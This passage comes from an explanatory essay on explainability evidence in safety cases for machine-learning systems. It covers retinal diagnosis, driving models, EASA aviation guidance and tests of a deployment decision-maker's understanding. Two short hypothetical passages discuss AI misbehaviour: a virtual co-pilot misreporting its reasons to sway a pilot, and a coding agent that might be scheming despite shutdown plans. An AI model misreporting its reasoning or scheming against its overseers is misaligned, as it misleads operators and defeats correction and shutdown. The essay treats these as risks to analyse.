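Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary at a stage if the lead is at least 30 percent.

| Stage | Number of criteria | Lead of the best causal method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hazard identification | 4 | 62.5% |
| Safety requirements | 2 | None (tie) |
| Data management | 3 | 50% |
| Model development | 1 | None (chain-of-causation trace ahead) |
| Verification | 2 | None (tie) |
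| Monitoring in use | 3 | None (tie) |
| Incident investigation | 4 | 50% |

The criteria for data management concern gaps in the data, whether the data are complete and representative, and whether engineers can trace data requirements back to known triggers. The criteria for incident investigation include locating the fault and distinguishing its root cause from symptoms. The three verdicts in favour of causal methods would not change if any single score were lowered by one step. In the worst case, their lead in data management would fall to 33 percent.

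### A test on driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tested whether three of the six methods produced the expected types of output on an NVIDIA driving model, which plans a path from camera images and gives a short reason in words. They used 1,996 real driving clips and added seven kinds of disturbance at various strengths: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. Including the clean clips, this made 79,840 cases.

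Each method produced the expected type of output, but the content was often poor. The structural causal model, which software had learned from the data, linked only brightness, darkness and noise to errors in the car's path. A looser statistical threshold added fog, but nothing recovered the other three disturbances. The team also tried to work out which disturbance had caused an error from its later effects. They were right 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for always guessing the most common disturbance.

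In one case, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when extra brightness sent its planned path 32 metres off. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the possible causes, the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause, and the driving model's stated reason didn't change. Across all cases where the disturbance went unmentioned and the path was more than a metre off, SHAP ranked the right disturbance in its top five about 53 percent of the time.

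A much simpler method did better. The team compared the clean and disturbed versions of the clips and found an effect for all seven disturbances. They describe this as a correlational screen, but they had added the disturbances themselves, so it was an experiment that measured the effects of intervening. It meets the demand for the size of an effect better than the causal model did, although direct experiment isn't one of the six methods they scored.

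### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend heavily on what "causal" means in the standards. Priyadershi and colleagues say that they read it as intervention in Pearl's sense, and that other readings would favour causal methods less. ISO's introduction to its AI document proposes a "causal model", but describes it as a way of reasoning about errors and their sources. An engineer could satisfy that with a well-supported account of how fog leads to a missed pedestrian, without using Pearl's mathematics. However, Priyadershi and colleagues note that the document lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques.

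ISO also places hazard analysis outside the document's scope and leaves it to vehicle-level safety work, although Priyadershi and colleagues cite the document for all but one of their hazard criteria. They acknowledge that five of the 19 criteria rest more on their interpretation than on the wording they cite. All five belong to the three stages in which the causal methods scored highest. The researchers did the scoring themselves and plan to have outside raters repeat it.

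Another weak point is their claim that SHAP can only ever deal in associations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed that this depends on how the analyst fills in missing features. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a scan shows fluid and 0 if it doesn't. Half of all scans show fluid, and a scanner mark appears on exactly those scans. For a scan with both, the output is 1/2 above average, and there are two ways to share out the credit:

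| How the analyst fills in missing features | Credit for fluid | Credit for the mark |
|---|---:|---:|
| From scans that match the known features | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| From all scans, whatever the known features | 1/2 | 0 |

The first method gives the mark credit because seeing it reveals that there is fluid. The second gives it none, because adding the mark to a scan wouldn't change the output. Janzing and colleagues proved that the second method is equivalent to intervening on the network's inputs. SHAP's creators had argued for the first method but used the second as an approximation, which meant that much of the software was already using the right method, although the justification given for it was wrong.

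*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the objection that the second method tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a mark without fluid, and recommends that analysts always state which method they used. For a claim about what a network responds to, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because an analyst using the first method could conclude that a network relies on a mark it ignores.

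Other versions of SHAP account for causes outside the network. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, although the season affects temperature. Suppose each degree adds 100 rentals, a normal winter day is 6 degrees colder than the yearly average, and today, in winter, is 3 degrees warmer than that average. The model predicts 300 more rentals than average, and standard SHAP would attribute all 300 to temperature. The causal version attributes −300 to the season, which is half of its indirect effect, and +600 to temperature, which reflects how warm today is for winter.

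Methods of this type need a causal graph, which supplies their causal content. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses a graph found by the PC algorithm, one of the two algorithms used in the driving study, which missed several disturbances. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) also starts from a learned graph, and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) scores the graph's arrows. Priyadershi and colleagues are right that an ordinary ranked list can't become a chain of causes. But the line between attribution and causal models is less sharp than their table suggests, and both would be unreliable if the graph were wrong.

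These objections don't undermine their most useful idea, which is to check whether an explanation is the right type before checking how good it is. They acknowledge that a method can pass the first check and still be wrong, since a causal model would get full marks for having arrows even if the arrows were false.

### Six criteria

Lee and colleagues classify accounts of a model's behaviour as a separate type of evidence, which they call mechanistic, alongside test results and comparisons. Six criteria can help a reviewer decide what such evidence is worth:

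- **Faithfulness.** The explanation names the factors that produced the behaviour. The team can check this by changing those factors.
- **Causal content.** It says what would happen if something changed, and confounders can't account for the result.
- **Coverage of failures and rare cases.** It holds for the network's mistakes and for unusual inputs, not only for typical ones.
- **Stability.** A tiny change in the input doesn't change the explanation unless it also changes how the network reached its output. Ward and Habli cite research showing that explanations can fail this test even when they match the model closely. If the network itself is unstable, a faithful explanation should change with it.
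- **Timeliness.** It arrives while someone can still act on it.
- **Intelligibility.** The people who have to use it can understand it.

An explanation doesn't need to meet all six for every claim. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, contrasts a project that needs to explain accidents afterwards with one that can't permit an accident at all and so needs to predict the model's behaviour. Four claims about the two-network retinal system make different demands:

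| Claim | Criteria that matter most | When, and for whom |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazards | Causal content, coverage | Before use, for safety engineers |
| The system uses signs of disease, not scanner artefacts | Faithfulness, causal content, stability | Before use, for developers and reviewers |
| A doctor can catch its errors | Coverage, timeliness, intelligibility | With each recommendation, for the doctor |
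| The hospital can investigate an incident | Faithfulness, causal content | Afterwards, for investigators |

### Have we found the hazards?

Suppose the hospital connects a new scanner and the first network draws a wrong map. The second network then recommends a routine appointment for an urgent patient, who loses sight while waiting. The safety team needs evidence about each of these steps, and a heat map of one scan provides hardly any.

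De Fauw and colleagues already have some evidence from an intervention. Retraining only the first network removed most of the errors on a new scanner, which strongly suggests that the problem was in the maps. The team could look for other triggers as the driving researchers did, by adding blur, noise or darkness to scans and measuring the effect on both the map and the recommendation.

AMLAS calls for developers to keep a log of the errors they expect, so they can design the rest of the system to handle them. For the retinal system, one entry would be urgent patients labelled routine. AMLAS reports 13 such errors by the AI and 20 by one of the human specialists on the same test. The log can't include a disease nobody thought of, so the team should claim that it has looked for hazards in stated ways, not that it has found them all.

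### Does it use signs of disease?

The two-network design makes this claim easier to support. If the second network sees only the map, a scanner mark can affect the recommendation only by changing the map. The team can add the mark to clean scans, erase it from marked ones, and compare the maps before and after. If a map stays exactly the same, the recommendation must too. The team must compare the first network's complete output, because a change too small for a doctor to see could still affect the second network.

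Finding no change in the map across 300 randomly chosen scans would be good evidence, by the rule of three, that the mark affects fewer than 1 percent of maps from that population, but it would not be evidence about other artefacts. The team also needs to show that disease does affect the output, for example by removing the fluid from a map and checking that the urgency falls. It should repeat this for small amounts of fluid and less common diseases, because a network could use the right signs in typical cases and something else in the rest.

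A team that includes attribution scores in its safety case has to state how it filled in missing features, because one common method can give a nonzero score to a feature that has no effect on the model's output.

### Can a doctor catch the errors?

The tissue map arrives with the recommendation and shows things that an eye doctor recognises, so it does well on timeliness and intelligibility. It does less well on coverage. A doctor who compares the map with the scan can catch some errors, such as fluid that the first network missed, and may also notice when the map is right but the recommendation doesn't fit it. But a disease that doesn't fit any of the map's tissue types may leave the map looking normal, which could reassure a doctor who would otherwise have been suspicious.

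The hospital should therefore report how many errors of each kind doctors catch, not how clear they find the maps. AMLAS gives the example of a six-month trial in which clinicians use such a system but make the decisions themselves and can override it. Such a trial would provide realistic evidence about common errors, but probably little about rare ones.

### Can the hospital investigate an incident?

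After a patient is harmed, a convincing explanation that may be false is worse than none. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, argue that a service robot's owner may be content with any reason that fits what the robot did, but that investigators need the true one. They also distinguish explanations of how a model used an input from those that include how training produced the model. If an image recogniser mistakes a turtle for a weapon, investigators will want the second type, because it may reveal where else the same mistake could happen.

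An investigation of a missed urgent case could go as follows:

1. Run the saved scan through the exact version of the system that was in use, and check that it gives the same recommendation.
2. Ask an expert to correct the map, and give the corrected map to the second network. If the recommendation becomes "urgent", the wrong map was responsible. If not, there is a fault in the second network, whether or not the first also made a mistake.
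3. Change the suspected features of the scan or map one at a time to find what made the difference.
4. Use influence functions to look for training scans that contributed to the error, then retrain without them to check.

The second step is a counterfactual test, which locates the fault without requiring anyone to interpret the weights. The test works only if the hospital has kept the scan and the software version. The driving study shows the risk of replacing such tests with an automatic diagnosis, since its causal model identified a symptom as the cause.

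These steps explain the recommendation, but an inquiry also has to explain the harm. Rerunning the network with a correct map can show that it would have recommended an urgent referral. To find out whether that referral would have saved the patient's sight, investigators need evidence about how quickly a doctor would have seen her and how well the treatment works at that stage of the disease.

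## Who has to understand the system, and how well?

Investigators may have weeks to find out why a network made one bad recommendation, while the doctor who received it had a few minutes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to account for such differences in its guidance. In March 2024 it published a concept paper for companies that want to use machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control or maintenance. The paper isn't binding, but companies can use it to see what evidence the agency expects to ask for.

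EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people information about how a system produces its results. The information must be understandable, reliable and relevant, and it must come at the right time and in the right amount of detail. What counts as right depends on the person, so EASA names four groups who need explanations:

- people who develop the system, such as software engineers and data scientists
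- the authorities that approve it
- people who work with it, such as pilots and air traffic controllers
- people who analyse what it did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators.

Pilots and controllers need what EASA calls operational explainability. They have to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done. Everyone else on the list needs development and post-operational explainability, which explains the system's workings in much more detail. Engineers, for example, want to know which inputs cause which outputs and find the conditions in which the model performs badly.

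### What engineers and investigators need

Nine of EASA's 19 objectives on explainability concern development and investigation. Under one of these, the company should work out why each group needs explanations. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help to detect bias, and help show that the system has no unintended behaviour.

Another objective is for the company to document the methods that will meet those needs. For image networks, EASA's examples include saliency maps and local approximations. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps hardly change when a network's weights are randomized, so a company that picks a method from this list would still have to show that the method is faithful to the network. EASA calls the list illustrative and expects better methods to emerge.

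Several objectives are about monitoring. The system has to indicate its confidence in its output and check that its inputs stay within the conditions in which the company guarantees its performance. If a runway network was trained only on afternoon images, this check should raise an alarm after dark. The pilot would then know that the test results no longer applied, which may be more useful in the air than an explanation of the network's estimates.

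A company must also record the data people will need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself. Investigators should be able to use the data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, and to see whether communication between the pilot and the system had broken down. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash. Recording this data is easier than explaining the network's weights, but without the data investigators couldn't rerun the network to test what went wrong.

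If a company moves an approved system to a new airport, it can reuse its list of who needs explanations and why, but EASA expects it to reassess the explanation methods, monitoring and recording. A company that buys a model may rely on the supplier's documentation of how to explain it. If that documentation is inadequate, the company has to find another way to meet the objective.

EASA treats all of these objectives as secondary to learning assurance, the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model does well enough on new data. EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance. That order seems right, since accurately explaining why a badly trained network fails wouldn't make the network safe to fly.

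### What a pilot needs

The remaining ten objectives are about the people who use the system. These users' needs depend on how much authority the system has, which EASA divides into levels. The concept paper gives detailed guidance only for Levels 1 and 2, and its comments on Level 3 are provisional.

| Level | Example | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A display that points out nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond what existing cockpit rules require |
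| 1B | An assistant that suggests where to divert | Enough to judge the suggestion |
| 2A | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Enough to work alongside it |
| 2B | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
| 3A | Several drones that one person supervises from the ground | Enough to override a decision |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no user |

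Engineers, authorities and investigators still need explanations at every level, including the last.

EASA says an explanation is relevant if it lets the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. The explanation might state the system's goal, the data it used, or the weight it gave to each factor. Pilots can't absorb all of that in an emergency, so the company also has to choose the level of detail. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and a pilot with little to do can take in more than one about to land.

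The timing of explanations is a separate objective. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew before doing so, because the change will affect how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, an explanation may only be useful afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more detail. EASA counts training as "latent explainability", since a pilot who has learned how a system works can often explain its actions without an explanation from the system.

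The most important objective requires the company to ensure "the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not this one. An explanation could meet those four and still be false. This is most worrying for a virtual co-pilot, which EASA wants to be able to notice when a pilot's strategy is poor and argue for a better one. If the co-pilot argues well but misreports its reasons, it could talk a pilot out of a correct decision.

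EASA also lets companies consider the user's general trust in the system when deciding how much detail an explanation should give. A user who trusts the system may be satisfied with less detail, but may also be the most likely to miss its mistakes. EASA warns elsewhere that users may make more mistakes if they rely too heavily on AI recommendations, and that an explanation that reports a malfunction shouldn't increase trust.

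### When nobody can open the black box

EASA accepts that developers won't always be able to understand a network's inner workings well enough to meet every objective. Once a company has planned the rest of its work, it must decide whether its explanations and learning assurance are sufficient. If they aren't, it must add a layer of protection against the remaining risk. For example, a monitor could check the network's output, disable the system if something goes wrong, and hand over to a conventional backup. Users might also be able to switch the function off.

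These protective measures resemble Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, and can be just as hard to build without another network. EASA lets them make up for gaps in explanation and learning assurance, but not for an incomplete safety or security assessment. The safety assessment must cover the measures too, and may require them to be independent of the network.

The fallback works best when engineers already know the right answers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ACAS X, which advises pilots much as ACAS Xu advises drones. Neural networks can compress its precalculated data, but they lose some information. A hybrid design called Safety Net saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Engineers can compare its advice with the original data, so they don't need to know how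 the networks represent that data. They have no such reference for a retinal scan or a camera image of a runway.

Aviation engineers assign each component an assurance level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA said it would at first reject applications with learned components at levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it would accept only level D. It cited its limited experience with its own guidance and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. These reasons don't imply that only an explanation could make such components safe, but a company couldn't avoid the refusal by supplying a good one.

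The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it calls black boxes unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation if people can't understand or track how they process inputs and reach decisions. It also argues that calling a system "AI" is no reason to accept less control or understanding. That argument is persuasive, but the association's position on black boxes would rule out some uses that testing and a good backup could support, such as a network that only points out nearby aircraft to a pilot who is already looking for them.

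### From guidance to rules

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that would turn much of this guidance into specifications. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA intends it as a general framework for trustworthy AI that can later extend to more areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes the agency as wanting systems that are "technically reliable and operationally understandable".

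According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary written for drone pilots, the proposal keeps Levels 1 and 2 and the requirement for operational explainability. Companies would rate each hazard by likelihood and by severity, from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact), and the result would determine how much assurance they need. The proposal excludes systems that continue to learn in use and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The second exclusion sounds narrower than the concept paper's refusal of levels A and B, so EASA may now be willing to consider some components it had previously ruled out.

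EASA told Halldale that the limit on criticality is initial. Companies could still retrain a model, but only offline, and they would have to introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. This matters for explanations as well as tests, because an explanation of one version may be false of the next.

The proposal doesn't yet connect to the existing rules for aircraft, flight operations and air traffic control. EASA planned to connect them in a second proposal, which AIN reported was due in 2026. That September, EASA (2026) listed its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities. The list included a draft third issue of the concept paper but not the second proposal. The draft covers advanced automation, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI, as EASA (2026) announced in June.

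Companies are also waiting for an industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee formed in 2019 is developing it, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases were due in mid-2027. For now, as Werner and colleagues point out, EASA has set objectives without specifying the tools or processes companies should use to meet them.

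ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, an international document that applies to all industries, describes ways to achieve explainability and relates them to the aims of different stakeholders at each stage of a system's life. Like EASA, it starts from the audience. Because it covers so many uses, it is more helpful for choosing a method than for deciding whether a particular pilot or doctor has understood enough.

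### Do explanations help the person in charge?

These documents assume that users make better decisions when they have explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of breathing failure (pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease) in written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases also included a model's predictions, and the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see these with or without explanations in the form of heat maps of the X-rays.

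The researchers deliberately biased some of the predictions. For example, they biased one model towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. A clinician who looked carefully at the heat map could have noticed that it highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---:|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
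| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost because of the biased model. Even that improvement could have been chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it gives hospitals no good reason to rely on clinicians to catch a biased model by looking at heat maps.

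The clinicians worked on written cases, and might have been more careful, or more rushed, with real patients. Heat maps are also a poor test of explanations in general, because they show which parts of an image affected the network's output but not which features in those parts mattered or why. A clinician who sees a highlighted lung can easily think of a good medical reason for the output that had no part in producing it.

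Explanations in words can mislead people too. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People and the system together performed no better with explanations than when people saw only the system's confidence.

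Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In their experiments, people solved mazes with help from an AI system that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion much easier to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. Checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much faster than solving a difficult maze.

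This suggests that users benefit most from explanations they can check. Doctors can check the retinal system's tissue map, but they can't check a sentence such as "the pattern is consistent with urgent disease" without making the diagnosis again. Similarly, pilots could check a claim that the nearest airport has closed, but not a claim that a route has the best overall balance of risks.

A company that wants to rely on a pilot or doctor to catch errors should therefore test the person and the system together, with enough wrong recommendations to measure how often the person catches them. If the system is wrong once in 20 cases, a trial of 100 ordinary cases will contain only about five errors. The company could add realistic errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and compare users who receive the explanation with users who don't. It would also need some long sessions with few errors, because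 people who expect mistakes may look harder for them than they would at work.

### The person who approves deployment

The person who decides whether a system goes into service may be a senior manager who didn't build it and has never looked at its training data. Because a coherent safety case no longer guarantees that anyone understands the system, Barrett and colleagues propose a method for making the manager's understanding explicit so that others can assess it.

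They take their account of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In her view, people understand a topic when they are committed to a connected body of information about it that is grounded in fact and responsive to evidence. They must also be able to use that information to draw conclusions, argue and perhaps act. A hospital manager who had memorised every claim in a safety case wouldn't meet this standard if she couldn't say which claims would no longer hold if the hospital bought a new scanner.

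Barrett and colleagues say that the decision-maker needs to understand four objects:

- **The safety justification:** the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to deploy.
- **The system in context:** the system itself and the environment it will operate in.
- **The decision in its frame:** what she is deciding, and the surrounding facts she needs in order to be accountable for the outcome.
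- **The choice of frame:** why she is looking at the decision in this way.

The last of these is easy to overlook. Moorfields could ask whether its network is safe enough to install, or whether it is a better use of money than hiring more specialists. The evidence about the network would be the same for both questions, but a manager might reasonably answer yes to one and no to the other.

### True enough for the decision

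The method has a written part and a personal part. The written part, called the Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is sufficient. Its writers have to show that the safety argument is coherent and based on evidence and fact. They have to show that it agrees with what outsiders know, or explain why it doesn't. They also have to list the argument's simplifications and show that each is true enough for the decision.

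Elgin calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". Physicists understand gases partly by treating molecules as points that don't attract each other, which isn't true of any real gas. A safety case for the retinal network might similarly rely on the assumption that new patients are like the 997 test patients. No two groups of patients are exactly alike, but the assumption may be true enough at the same hospital with the same scanner, though it wasn't for the other manufacturer's scanner.

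This gives defenders of approximate explanations a partial answer to Rudin. Elgin could agree that such explanations sometimes misdescribe the model, but ask whether the errors matter for the decision being made. "The network looks for fluid" might be true enough for a manager deciding whether to run a trial in which doctors also read every scan. It wouldn't be true enough for deciding to let the network discharge patients on its own, because the patients at risk might be those whose disease produces no fluid. Calling a simplification felicitous doesn't show that it is harmless. The team still needs evidence about the cases it leaves out, and those may be hard to find with an opaque network.

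### Testing the decision-maker

The personal part is a Personal Understanding Statement. It takes the form of a small safety case whose main claim is that the decision-maker understands enough to make this decision on the basis of the written document. It has a sub-claim for each of the four objects, and she supports each one by demonstrating five abilities. For the safety justification at Moorfields, the tests might be:

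| Ability | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Reason | Work out which claims depend on the type of scanner |
| Explain | Say why 252 urgent patients can't support the word "never" |
| Predict | Say what is likely to happen to the error rate with scans from high-street optometrists |
| Challenge | Find a defeater that isn't in the safety case |
| Revise | Change the decision, or defend it, after seeing a new test result |

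Four objects and five abilities make 20 combinations. The decision-maker must also record what she doesn't understand and whether it matters. She can rely on experts for some things if she has good reason to. Barrett and colleagues treat a feeling of unease as a possible sign of a defeater that nobody has put into words.

The researchers tried the method on a fictional firm, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. The firm wants an AI agent based on a frontier model to write code for its products, and the risk is that the agent might be scheming. The researchers, who played the roles involved, could start from DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the outside review of it, but RobotCorp's decision also depends on its own robots, engineers and checks.

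As the researchers tried to show that RobotCorp understood enough, they revised the decision, the system and the safety argument. The argument relied partly on the firm being able to shut the agent down if it detected a problem. The researchers raised three challenges about timing: the delay between detection and response, the possibility that the agent would become more capable in the meantime, and the code already in robots that customers had bought. The last is especially awkward because shutting down the agent doesn't remove code it has already written.

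The researchers also found that a firm like RobotCorp would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which it could build into its own safety case. Frontier developers don't currently give customers these, so a manager could pass every test on RobotCorp's robots and still have little basis for her beliefs about the model inside the agent.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a harder case, the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They found that the argument still had to be tethered to something, but that when uncertainty is this high, the tether may be a theory rather than a direct measurement of a system. They add that it may be useful to recognize that one can't understand a highly advanced AI. That could give someone with the power to refuse deployment a good reason to refuse it.

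The trial is evidence that people can apply the method and that doing so can expose gaps in a safety argument, but not that the tests work. No decision-maker has taken the tests, which Barrett and colleagues devised for every object and ability. We don't know how long the tests would take, whether two examiners would agree on the results, or whether managers who did well would make safer decisions.

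### Does this measure the manager instead of the machine?

A high exam score for the person who approved a network does not make the network itself safer. If the retinal system misses a rare disease, it will still miss it however well the manager can explain the rule of three. The score could even do harm if a regulator accepted it in place of tests on the network.

But the manager's decision also affects patients. She chooses which hospitals get the system, whether a doctor reads every scan, and what happens when somebody reports a new kind of error. A manager who can predict that a new scanner might invalidate the existing tests is more likely to ask for new ones before connecting the scanner. The written part of the method is also about the machine, since whoever writes it has to justify the evidence and simplifications. The RobotCorp exercise suggests that most of the benefit may come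 from this part.

The objection is stronger when nobody has the understanding that the manager is supposed to acquire. Her developers can teach her the test results, the training data and the known failures of an opaque network, but not why it cleared a particular scan if they don't know themselves. She could answer every question to the examiners' satisfaction by repeating the developers' best guess, because the examiners learned it from the same developers. The entry in her record of what she doesn't understand would be more useful than those answers, but only if she was willing to write it down and somebody was willing to delay the deployment because of it.

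Researchers could check whether the personal tests add anything by giving managers a mix of sound safety cases and cases with planted faults, such as a test set that leaves out one type of scanner, and asking which they would approve for deployment. If managers with high scores rejected more of the faulty cases without rejecting more of the sound ones, the scores would be useful evidence about the decision. Researchers would still need to compare the tests with something simpler, such as giving the manager another week to read the case or paying an independent engineer to look for faults in it.
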